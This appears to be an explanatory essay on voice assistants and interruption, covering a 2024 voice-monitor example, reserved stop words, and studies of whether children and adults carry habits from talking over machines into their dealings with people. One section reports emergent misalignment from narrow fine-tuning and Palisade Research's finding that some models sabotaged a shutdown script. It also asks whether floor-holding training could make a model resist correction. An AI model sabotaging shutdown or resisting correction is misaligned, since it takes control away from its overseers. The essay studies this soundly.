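The 2024 report gives error rates for an early monitor of this type. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began speaking in a voice like the user's, so OpenAI added software that ended the conversation if the model strayed from its approved voices. In OpenAI's tests in English, the software caught every meaningful deviation, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. The GPT-Live card does not report how often the model stops when a user tells it to.

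Monitors have limits too. OpenAI points out that a correction can't take back audio the user has already heard. A developer can hold speech until a check has approved it, but that delays every reply. Stopping the speech also doesn't stop the task. If an app's check flags a request, the app has to block the action itself, because OpenAI's background model keeps working even after GPT-Live is told to stop talking about the request.

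### Could holding the floor teach a model to resist correction?

A further objection is that a model trained to keep talking through interruptions might learn to treat people's attempts to stop it as obstacles in general, and then resist when they try to correct its work or shut it down. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and doesn't work against it.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in other areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the resulting model also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In the same year, Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script to keep solving maths problems. If training models to finish their tasks can have that result, it is reasonable to ask whether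 training voice assistants to finish their sentences when interrupted could also make them resist shutdown.

But Betley and colleagues found that the reason for the behaviour mattered. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model wrote the same code and the wider hostility didn't appear. An assistant that learns to keep talking after "mhm" is doing what the user wants, which is different from learning to win an argument. Its training can also include many examples of stopping immediately when the user says "stop" or "wait".

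In systems like GPT-Live, one model handles the conversation and another does tasks such as booking a flight. Training the voice model to keep talking when interrupted therefore wouldn't directly change how the background model reacts to a cancellation. But a voice model that dismissed objections might never pass the cancellation on.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether floor-holding spreads in this way. To test it directly, researchers could train three copies of one speech model: one to yield to all speech, one to talk through most interruptions, and one to talk through backchannels but always stop for a reserved word. They would then give all three the same tasks outside conversation, try to correct or halt them partway, and count how often each complied. If the second copy complied less often than the first, the worry would have some support. The third copy would show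 whether a reserved word prevents the problem.

Until someone runs such a test, the possibility is a reason for developers to be careful about how they train a model to hold the floor. It is a weak reason to make the model stop for every "mhm", because stopping for those has no established connection with corrigibility either.

### Yielding to everything or to one command

Unconditional yielding helps oversight because users don't have to learn a command. A frightened or confused user might say "no, no, no" or "hang on", and an assistant that stops for any speech will stop for either. A reserved word works only if the user remembers it and the software recognises it. The robot that Cao and colleagues built to obey "stop" sometimes missed the word.

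An assistant that yields to every sound gives the user much less control over tasks. If any sound could cancel a booking, a user who said "mhm" while hearing the baggage rules would lose the flight. Designers would have to let tasks continue when speech is interrupted, as GPT-Live does, so users could interrupt only the speech. A reserved stop command is rare and deliberate enough for designers to let it halt the task too.

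An assistant that yielded to every sound would also make important stops hard to find. At the rate in Lu and colleagues' recordings, it would break off about 128 times in an hour of conversation, and someone reviewing the call would struggle to find the one time the user objected to what it was doing. A record of reserved stops would show that objection, and a company could check whether each stop had worked.

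Control depends most on whether the stop is carried out by the model or by something outside it. OpenAI's sample instructions for a debate partner let the model cut in eagerly but require it to stop at once if the user says "stop" or "wait" or asks to finish. This has the form of a reserved stop, but the model still has to hear the word, recognise it and comply. A separate program that listens for the word and cuts playback works even if the model doesn't comply. It is closer to the small, checkable module that Carey had in mind, though a button is simpler still.

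A program that listens for a single word will also make mistakes. A user who asks, "Does the express stop at North station?" has said the word without wanting anything to stop. If the program cuts the sound and holds back the next payment, the mistake causes only a moment's silence and a short question. If it cancels the booking, the user may lose the seat. The reserved word should therefore pause both the speech and the task, and the app should cancel only after the user confirms.

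## Children who learned a conversational habit from a voice agent

Parents worried about smart speakers' effect on children's manners years before assistants could listen while talking. Walk (2016), the parent of a four-year-old, complained in *Amazon Echo is magical. It's also turning my kid into an asshole* that the girl could get whatever she wanted from the device without saying "please". Walk doubted that a child understands "why you can boss Alexa around but not a person", and asked Amazon for a mode in which the speaker would respond only to "Alexa, please".

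In January 2018 the research company ChildWise warned that children used to barking orders at assistants might later become aggressive towards people. According to the BBC's *Amazon Alexa to reward kids who say*, the company had noticed that almost none of the children it talked to said "please" or "thank you" to their devices. This is evidence about how children treat machines, but the aggression towards people was only a prediction.

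These complaints were about giving orders, not interrupting. But both the complaints and the worry about assistants that always let themselves be interrupted rest on the assumption that habits people form with machines carry over to their dealings with other people.

### Rewarding "please"

In April, Amazon (2018) announced Magic Word, a feature for children that responds to "please" with something like "Thanks for asking so nicely" and doesn't penalise a child who leaves the word out. The NZ Herald reported that, according to Amazon, parents had asked in product comments for a way to teach etiquette. In 2017 the toymaker Mattel had proposed a speaker that would carry out a task only if the child said "please", but it abandoned the product. Amazon told the BBC that child development experts had advised against refusing requests, because it feels like punishment and doesn't work.

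Google released its version, Pretty Please, on its smart speakers that November. In *7 ways the Google Assistant can help you survive the holidays*, Rincon (2018) presented it as encouragement for the whole family, "adults included!"

Neither announcement reports a test of whether children became more polite to people. Amazon said it would see how parents and children reacted and probably extend the feature if they welcomed it, which would measure the feature's popularity. Amazon was still promoting Magic Word when it launched its children's speaker in the UK in 2021. The feature is also irrelevant to interrupting, since a child can say "please" while talking over someone.

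The University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018) reported that many psychologists thought politeness to assistants mattered less than parents feared. It quoted Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who later helped test whether children who learn a way of speaking from a machine also use it with people.

### Teaching children to say "bungo"

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, taught children a made-up word. The 22 children, aged five to ten and from 19 families, all had some experience with assistants such as Siri or Alexa. Each child talked to an animated character on a tablet. A hidden researcher chose what the character said, and software turned it into a synthetic voice.

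The character told the child that it sometimes started speaking very slowly and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. After a few minutes of chat, it slowed to less than a quarter of its usual pace, so a three-second sentence took over thirteen seconds. When the child said "bungo", the character thanked them for the reminder and sped up. Fourteen children used the word the first time the character slowed down, and the other eight needed one to three reminders.

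Each child then had four more conversations in which the other party slowed down without mentioning the word:

1. A second character, with a different voice, chatted with the child.
2. The researcher left the room for five minutes, and the child's parent, who had watched the earlier sessions, occasionally slowed down while they talked.
3. The researcher, whom the child had not met before that day, came back to interview the child and asked three of the questions very slowly.
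4. The parent tried it again at home, ideally within a day, and emailed a description of what happened.

| Who slowed down | Children tested | Said "bungo" |
|---|---|---|
| Second character | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| Researcher | 22 | 4 (18%) |
| Parent, at home | 20 | 11 (55%) |

Three children are missing from the parents' row because their parents forgot to slow down or ran out of time. The figures for home are based on what the parents reported.

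### A joke for parents, patience for strangers

Children said "bungo" to the second character matter-of-factly, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the laboratory did so playfully. One girl told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!", then tried the word with a grin. One boy responded to his mother by slowing his own speech, and when she said "bungo", he repeated the character's line about the reminder. Several parents independently described the word as an inside joke.

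Most children waited for the researcher to finish the slow question and then answered it. Some seemed to notice the change. One boy put down his toy, stared at the researcher, grinned at his mother and seemed to be holding back laughter, but he didn't say the word. Hiniker told GeekWire that the children had taken the "socially safe route" of not interrupting someone who was talking to them.

Only two of the children who had said "bungo" to a parent also said it to the researcher. So 11 children used it with the parent but not the researcher, and at most two used it with the researcher but not the parent. If the two outcomes were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 45 tries. Boredom doesn't explain the drop either, because more than half the children used the word again at home afterwards.

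How formal the conversation felt may have mattered as much as how well the child knew the listener. The researcher was a stranger, but also an adult in charge, conducting an interview with set questions. An interviewee has less freedom to interrupt than a child chatting with a parent. The one child who immediately said "bungo" to the researcher was joking and pushing her chair around the room.

Still, the result is some evidence that children can tell which manners belong with a machine. Hiniker and colleagues cite earlier research in which children as young as two spoke differently to a parent and to an unfamiliar adult. That is some reassurance for parents like Walk, although Walk's daughter was younger than anyone in the "bungo" study. It is less reassuring for parents worried about how their children talk to family, because the children did use the habit with the people they knew best.

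### Why an invented word says little about interrupting

Because "bungo" is an invented word, a child who says it must have learned it in the study, whereas a child could have learned to interrupt anywhere. But using an invented word also makes the result hard to apply to bad manners. Nobody had ever told these children not to say "bungo", while adults have told most children many times not to interrupt. Carry-over could therefore be weaker for interrupting than for a new word, because interrupting breaks a rule children already know. It could also be stronger, since a child may talk over an assistant every day for years, and the laboratory session lasted only about 46 minutes on average.

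The children also learned the word through explicit instruction, with reminders and an immediate reward. An assistant that always yields doesn't explicitly teach children to interrupt. They would have to pick up the habit from finding that interrupting works, and a study of direct teaching can't show how readily they do that.

The parents' behaviour also made the children more likely to say the word. The parents slowed down the way the characters had, and sped up when the child said it. Six of the 19 children said at least once that their parent was acting like a robot. Some may have been joining in a game about machines rather than treating their parent like one.

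Children often said "bungo" in the middle of someone's sentence, but the word is a request to go on, only faster, so it is closer to a collaborative contribution than to an interruption. Hiniker and colleagues didn't compare how often children interrupted people before and after meeting the characters, so they would have missed a rise in ordinary interruptions.

Based on this result, the researchers suggest that agents could also teach useful habits, such as waiting for an opening instead of interrupting. But if children use what they learn from a machine only when joking with family, they may not become more patient with classmates either. Anyone who thinks the carry-over is too weak for rude habits to matter should also expect little from features that reward children for saying "please".

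### Children talking over machines

Research on family life with smart speakers has mostly relied on people's memories and device logs. Garg and Sengupta (2020), in *He Is Just Like Me*, interviewed 18 families and collected their Google Home activity logs to compare how adults and children used the speaker. Such logs can show who asked for what, but researchers would have to record the room to learn whether a child interrupted a parent to ask.

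Two recent studies observed children with talking toys. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes researchers filming 14 children at London children's centres as they played with Gabbo, a soft toy that holds conversations. The toy sometimes ignored the children's interruptions and mistook parents' voices for the child's. Several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to be listening.

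*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) observed groups of children. Three girls asked a toy to play music, one joining in on another's request. When it stayed silent, they repeated themselves, moved closer and got louder. Eventually it played a song they disliked. One girl told it to "stop playing this song", but it kept playing because it recognised only a specific shutdown command. The girls then said "go to sleep" several times, louder each time, while shaking and banging the toy.

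Schegloff found that speakers competing for a turn also get louder and repeat themselves, so the girls may have been using what they already knew from talking with people. The worry about deferential machines is that a toy that yields to everything might teach children that interrupting always works, but the girls' experience suggests that a toy that doesn't respond could teach them to shout. Neither study followed the children into later conversations to check for either habit.

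### Counting interruptions

In late 2025, 23 German schoolchildren aged 9 to 13 spent a lesson with a voice tutor based on Google's Gemini, which could see their screens as they learned to program. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) counted 220 interruptions, about ten per child, and 96 occasions when a child spoke while the tutor kept talking.

The children had good reasons to cut in. The tutor's explanations were typically 34 words long, compared with six for the children's remarks. In turns where there was a mistake to discuss, the tutor overlooked it 61.5 per cent of the time. The children asked for a pause or for time to work alone 54 times. Some of these requests were polite, such as "Could you please be quiet? Thank you."

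The count of 220 interruptions partly measures the tutor's behaviour, because Jacobs and colleagues counted an interruption only when the tutor's speech broke off. A child who cut the tutor off by saying "Four times" was counted as interrupting, although this could have been a helpful early answer. A child who said "Wait, wait" and got no response was counted as talking in parallel. Across both counts, the tutor stopped in 70 per cent of 316 overlaps. The study doesn't compare this with how the same children talked over their teacher or each other, so it can't show whether they carried the habit over to conversations with people.

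*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) counted how many exchanges children had per session, adjusted for session length, when they told stories with a chatbot, a parent or both. A child who waits politely and one who constantly interrupts could get the same score. None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed here measures whether a child who is used to interrupting a machine interrupts people more.

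Researchers could study such habits with measures they already use for conversations between mothers and children. *It's My Turn! Interpretable Methods Reveal Developmental Differences from Mother-Child Conversational Dynamics* (2026), which doesn't involve AI, lists several, including response time, length of overlaps and frequency of interruptions.

A suitable experiment would randomly give families one of two versions of the same assistant for several months. One version would stop whenever anyone spoke. The other would stop immediately for "stop", but would continue through "mhm", act on corrections without stopping, and finish its clause before taking a new request. A third group would get no assistant until the study ended, to show whether either version changed anything.

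Researchers would record each child before and after the trial, both at a family meal and in conversation with an unfamiliar adult who spoke at a normal pace. Coders who didn't know which version the family had would count the child's interruptions per minute of other people's speech, leaving out backchannels and helpful contributions. They would also note who gave way and whether the child apologised. Researchers would use the assistant's records to measure how much each child had practised interrupting it.

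The study would have to be much larger than the one with "bungo". For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, the number of children needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is how much children typically differ from one another (the standard deviation) and $\delta$ is the difference to be detected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that children interrupt 12 times an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and that the always-yielding assistant adds 2. Each group would need about 141 children. If the recordings made beforehand predicted the later ones fairly well (a correlation of 0.6), about 90 would be enough, still four times as many as Hiniker and colleagues had in total.

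The coders should also count the parents' interruptions, because parents would be using the assistant too, and a child who began to interrupt more might be copying them.

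## Whether adults carry habits from AI over to people

Adults have had decades of practice at taking turns, so a voice assistant might change their manners less than a child's. But many of them also talk to assistants every day, at work and at home. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, argue that people could learn habits from obliging machines and then use them on each other. They call this norm leakage. It would happen in four steps:

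1. A chatbot or voice assistant answers quickly and helpfully however the user speaks to it, so the user saves effort by being blunt and loses nothing.
2. The user gives more orders and makes less of the effort that another person would expect in return.
3. The machine never takes offence, so the user never has to apologise or explain, and the blunt style becomes a habit.
4. The user talks to a person in a situation that feels similar, and the habit appears there as curt requests, harsh judgements or impatience.

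Gu and colleagues think that sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter and agree with their users, makes this worse. They cite research in which eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. An assistant that goes quiet whenever its user speaks is similarly obliging, but none of the experiments they describe is about interrupting.

Since the 1990s, researchers working under the heading "computers are social actors" have found influence in the other direction, with people bringing human manners, including politeness and turn-taking, to computers. The callers at US West who waited for the end of a phrase were doing this, and so were the people who felt rude saying "stop" to the robot Luna. Both kinds of influence could affect the same person. Someone might start polite to an assistant, drop the politeness after a month because it makes no difference,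 and then begin to drop it with colleagues.

Gu and colleagues base the last step on research into how behaviour spreads from one setting to another. For example, people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. But recycling has the same purpose in both places. Interrupting an assistant saves time and hurts nobody, while interrupting a colleague may cause offence, so people have a reason to treat the two differently.

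### A harsher verdict on a stranger's joke

The main experiments that Gu and colleagues cite are in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,261 people online for two studies. Each participant spent two and a half minutes typing messages to a partner as they tried to write a funny caption for a photo together. The researchers told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Every partner was actually GPT-4, with slightly different instructions so that "Alex" sounded human. Participants then gave a score from 1 to 10 to the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called Taylor.

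People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor a lower rating. In the first study, the two groups' averages differed by 0.24 standard deviations (d = 0.24). If ratings follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the one who thought they had worked with an AI would give the lower rating about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the partner made no difference.

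The second study found the same difference when participants knew that Taylor would see the rating, and a slightly smaller one (d = 0.21) when only the researchers would see it. So the people who had worked with an AI weren't just being less tactful. They hadn't become used to better jokes either, because 946 other people found the captions from both groups equally funny.

Participants were also more demanding with a partner they believed was an AI, asked it for more captions and wrote fewer themselves. However, they were no less polite to it, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people stop being polite to machines because politeness is useless.

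Neither study had a group that worked alone, so the results don't show whether the AI made people harsher or the supposed human made them kinder. More importantly for turn-taking, both groups had much the same obliging partner and differed mainly in whether they believed it was an AI or a human. If believing a partner is an AI is enough to make people judge others more harshly, an assistant that finishes its sentences could have the same effect as one that always stops when interrupted.

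Participants rated Taylor's caption immediately after the chat, and Tey and colleagues don't know how long the effect lasts. The effect didn't depend on how much experience people had with conversational AI, so the study shows no sign of a habit that grows with use. This is a weak test of habit, though, because heavy users might have become harsher judges regardless of which partner they had that day. The result makes it more plausible that a session with an assistant could leave someone impatient in their next conversation, but the participants typed, so the study couldn't test whether they would talk over someone.

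### Playing with a bot, then with a person

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, studied cooperation in two experiments with 4,171 people in total. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns most by defecting while the other cooperates, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

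Each participant first played ten rounds with a simple program, which the researchers described as either a robot or another participant. Depending on the group, the program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played "tit for tat", cooperating first and then copying the participant's previous move. Participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

Participants who first played with a "robot" later cooperated less with a human partner. In the second experiment, their odds of cooperating were about 26 per cent lower, so someone who would otherwise have cooperated in half the rounds would do so in roughly 43 per cent. The effect was larger in the first experiment, but there the participants who had played with a robot were also more likely to doubt that their next partner was human. Harrell and Traeger changed how they matched players in the second experiment, and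 this difference in suspicion disappeared. Participants also felt less empathy for a robot partner, which explained part of the later drop in cooperation.

People cooperated more with the next person after a first partner that always cooperated or played tit for tat than after a random partner, although in the second experiment this difference faded by about the fifth round. After a first partner that always defected, they became less cooperative as the rounds went on. These effects were about as strong when people thought the first partner was a robot as when they thought it was human.

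The bot that always cooperated is the closest thing in these experiments to an assistant that always yields. People took advantage of it, cooperating with it less than with a supposed person who was just as generous, but playing with it made them treat the next person better. This counts against the idea that an obliging machine makes people selfish, at least over ten rounds. The bot that always defected put people in a less considerate mood, and an assistant that talks over its users might do the same.

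That comparison is limited because the players chose between two colours on a screen and never spoke. Defecting also cost the other player money, while an assistant loses nothing when its user interrupts. The experiments don't show whether someone who cooperates less in a game also interrupts people more often.

### Machines with feelings, people with fewer

In Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024), people watched or read about an AI, rather than interacting with one, and then made choices that affected human workers. In one of the five main studies, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service. Some read a description emphasising that it picked up nuances in a customer's voice and adjusted its tone to their emotional needs. Others read that it summarised the customer's details so that they wouldn't have to repeat them to a human operator. Participants could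 then donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for the company's human staff. About 37 per cent of those who read about the emotional assistant donated, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation. A machine that seems to have feelings looks more like a person, so people's idea of a person moves some way towards the machine. On a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being), those who had read about the emotional assistant rated it 39, while the other group rated theirs 28. They also rated a human operator slightly lower, at 84 compared with 88. In another study, an AI that was good at medical diagnosis but had no emotional skills didn't lower people's ratings of human beings.

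A caller who sees an operator as slightly less of a person might be quicker to interrupt them, but a fall of four or five points out of 100 is small. Refusing to donate 25 cents is also very different from interrupting someone who can object. The effect depends on how much feeling the machine seems to have, and whether it yields when a user interrupts may not matter.

### Who interrupts the assistant

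In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) counted how often people interrupted a machine, but not how often they interrupted other people. They had 21 women and 19 men order items through a smart speaker that a hidden experimenter controlled. Each person did six shopping tasks, each with a different assistant. Two assistants had feminine voices, two had masculine voices and two had ambiguous voices.

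In every task, the assistant misunderstood one item whose name could mean two things. For example, it might say, "Okay, I found red archery bow. Should I add it to the cart?" when the user wanted another kind of bow. The researchers recorded an interruption if the user started talking before the assistant had finished.

Men interrupted after 21 of 106 errors (19.8 per cent) and women after 12 of 125 (9.6 per cent). The assistant's apparent gender made no significant difference to how often people interrupted, but with only 33 interruptions across three voices, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Men smiled, nodded, frowned or otherwise responded without words about twice as often to a feminine voice as to a masculine one.

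Mahmood and Huang see the interruptions as impolite and suggest they may reflect the authority men are used to having. But the assistant had already finished one sentence and named the wrong item, and by the rules of Sacks and colleagues, someone else may start speaking at the end of a sentence. Saying "no, the other kind" at that point is a useful correction. Apart from the errors, men and women didn't differ significantly in how often they and the assistant talked over each other. None of this explains why men corrected the assistant early twice as often as women did, but it makes a general lack of respect less likely.

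The study is relevant to assistants that always yield because many of them have sounded like women. Mahmood and Huang note that Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant all had feminine voices by default. They cite a United Nations report and other research warning that this reinforces an image of women as people who take orders. If habits spread most easily between similar situations, someone who spends years interrupting an assistant that sounds like a woman might come to interrupt women in particular. Cao and colleagues noted that people already seem to interrupt women more.

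Mahmood and Huang didn't observe how the same men talked to women, before or after the experiment. The men may have brought an existing habit to the machine, as the older research on computers would predict, in which case the assistant didn't cause it. Designers could still avoid the association by offering a range of voices and not defaulting to a feminine one. They wouldn't need to change when the assistant stops talking.

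In Mahmood and Huang's study, the assistant and male participants talked over each other about half as often when the assistant apologised for its mistake as when it offered a $10 credit. Mahmood and Huang suggest that people find it rude to interrupt an apology. Designers could use apologies to reduce interruptions, but a feminine voice that keeps apologising so that men will let it finish would strengthen the stereotype.

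### Keeping machines and people apart

In 2019, before chatbots could converse fluently, Burton and Gaskin's *Thank You, Siri* measured how polite 274 people were to digital assistants and how polite they were in general. Gaskin became interested when his five-year-old daughter kept ordering Alexa to tell her jokes, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Yelling at Siri or Alexa doesn't make you a jerk* (2019). He asked her to say "please", but the word confused the device.

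The researchers expected people who were rude to assistants to be ruder to others too, but found no such link. Even people who shouted at their devices reported being kind to their neighbours. This is surprising because, even if habits never spread from machines to people, those who are more polite in general would probably treat both better. Either the participants kept the two settings well apart or the measurements were too imprecise to detect the link.

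The study could also have missed a small effect. With 274 people, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.17. The difference Tey and colleagues found is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12, which a study of this size would miss about half the time. All the participants were college students, and some of the evidence about their manners was self-reported.

Burton's explanation is that being mean to a robot has no consequences, whereas a person is likely to get angry. Gu and colleagues think people form the bad habit because nobody objects when they do it to a machine. But the same difference also explains why the habit might not last among people, since colleagues will soon say "let me finish" to someone who starts cutting them off.

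Adults are also used to following different rules in different places. A judge can interrupt lawyers in court and still let friends finish their stories. Some evidence suggests that people judge behaviour towards bots by a separate standard. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, participants decided whether to give a token to someone who had refused to give one to a third party. They gave in 22 per cent of cases when that person had refused a bot, and in 16 per cent when the person had refused a human. The children who said "bungo" to their parents but seldom to a researcher seem to have made similar distinctions.

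The experiments that found an effect were short. Tey and colleagues tested people within minutes, and Harrell and Traeger tested them over ten rounds of a game. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are in daily life. They cite one four-week study in which people who used a chatbot more reported socialising less with other people. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, and people with less company may have talked to the chatbot more. Even if adults do become more abrupt over the next decade, it will be hard to tell whether assistants caused it, since messaging apps already encourage people to be brief.

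These points make a large effect on adults' manners unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. They are strongest for older assistants, which nobody could mistake for a person. Newer ones say "mhm", pause and laugh, which makes it harder for adults to keep their habits with assistants separate from their habits with people.

### When the assistant seems more human

BYU Marriott's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019) reports that Burton and Gaskin expected the effects on people to grow as devices became more lifelike. Burton said that a study with Vector, a small robot with expressive eyes and a moving head, would have found a much stronger effect. Gu and colleagues likewise argue that habits spread more easily between situations that seem alike.

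This complicates the argument that assistants should follow human turn-taking to protect human manners. An assistant that sometimes finishes its sentence gives the user less practice at interrupting. But because it behaves more like a person, the habits the user does practise with it may be more likely to carry over to people.

Human-like turn-taking helps only if it reduces rude interruptions of the assistant by a larger factor than it increases the rate at which they carry over to people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone rudely interrupts a plainly mechanical assistant 20 times a day, and that every 100 such interruptions lead to one extra interruption of a person. That makes 0.2 extra interruptions of people a day. A more human assistant that sometimes holds its turn might halve the rude interruptions to 10, but if its likeness to a person tripled the rate of carry-over, there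 would be 0.3 extra interruptions of people a day.

The worst combination in this example is an assistant that sounds human and always yields. It would lead to 0.6 extra interruptions a day, because the user gets the full amount of practice at interrupting and carries the habit over to people at the higher rate. Advanced Voice Mode came close to this combination. GPT-Live, which doesn't stop for everything, could be better or worse.

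There is also evidence that a more human-like machine might do less harm. In the experiments by Tey and colleagues, people who believed that GPT-4 was a person called Alex judged Taylor more kindly than those who knew it was an AI. Harrell and Traeger also suggest that more human-like robots might draw out more empathy and cooperation. Kim and McGill's results suggest the opposite, but their participants knew that they were reading about a machine. An honest assistant can't reproduce the Alex effect, because it depended on deceiving people. The realistic choice is between a machine that seems mechanical and one that seems to have feelings although its users know it is a machine, and Kim and McGill's warning applies to the second.

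They also reversed the effect by describing a dancing robot as able to see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Watching this robot dance made people rate other human beings as more human. They think its strange abilities reminded people that it belonged in a different category from humans.

An assistant could therefore take turns as people do while making it obvious that it is a machine. Gu and colleagues suggest voices that don't sound human, and a clear signal when a machine hands a caller over to a person. A phone agent could say, "I'm putting you through to a member of staff now." That takes a couple of seconds and might help callers adjust their manners before they speak to the person, but none of these studies tested whether callers then interrupt less.

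### The count that is missing

OpenAI said in 2024 that deferential models might influence social norms, and Popular Science's *Researchers worry about AI turning humans into jerks* took this to mean that users could start interrupting people. The evidence for this is only indirect, because none of these experiments measured how often people interrupt each other after using a voice assistant.

Researchers could run a short, fairly simple version of the test by adapting the method used by Tey and colleagues. Each participant would spend ten minutes planning a trip with a voice assistant. As in the trial proposed for children, half would use an assistant that always stops when interrupted and half would use one that doesn't. Both versions would have the same voice, and everyone would know it was an AI. Each participant would then plan something with a stranger who hadn't used either version,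 while software recorded who talked over whom. Coders would pick out the interruptions, as in the children's trial.

If the effect were as small as d = 0.24, a study would need about 270 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is fewer than Tey and colleagues recruited in total, though recording conversations takes more work than collecting ratings. A difference right after the session might only reflect the participant's mood, so the researchers would also need to record a second conversation at least a day later, before the participant had used the assistant again.
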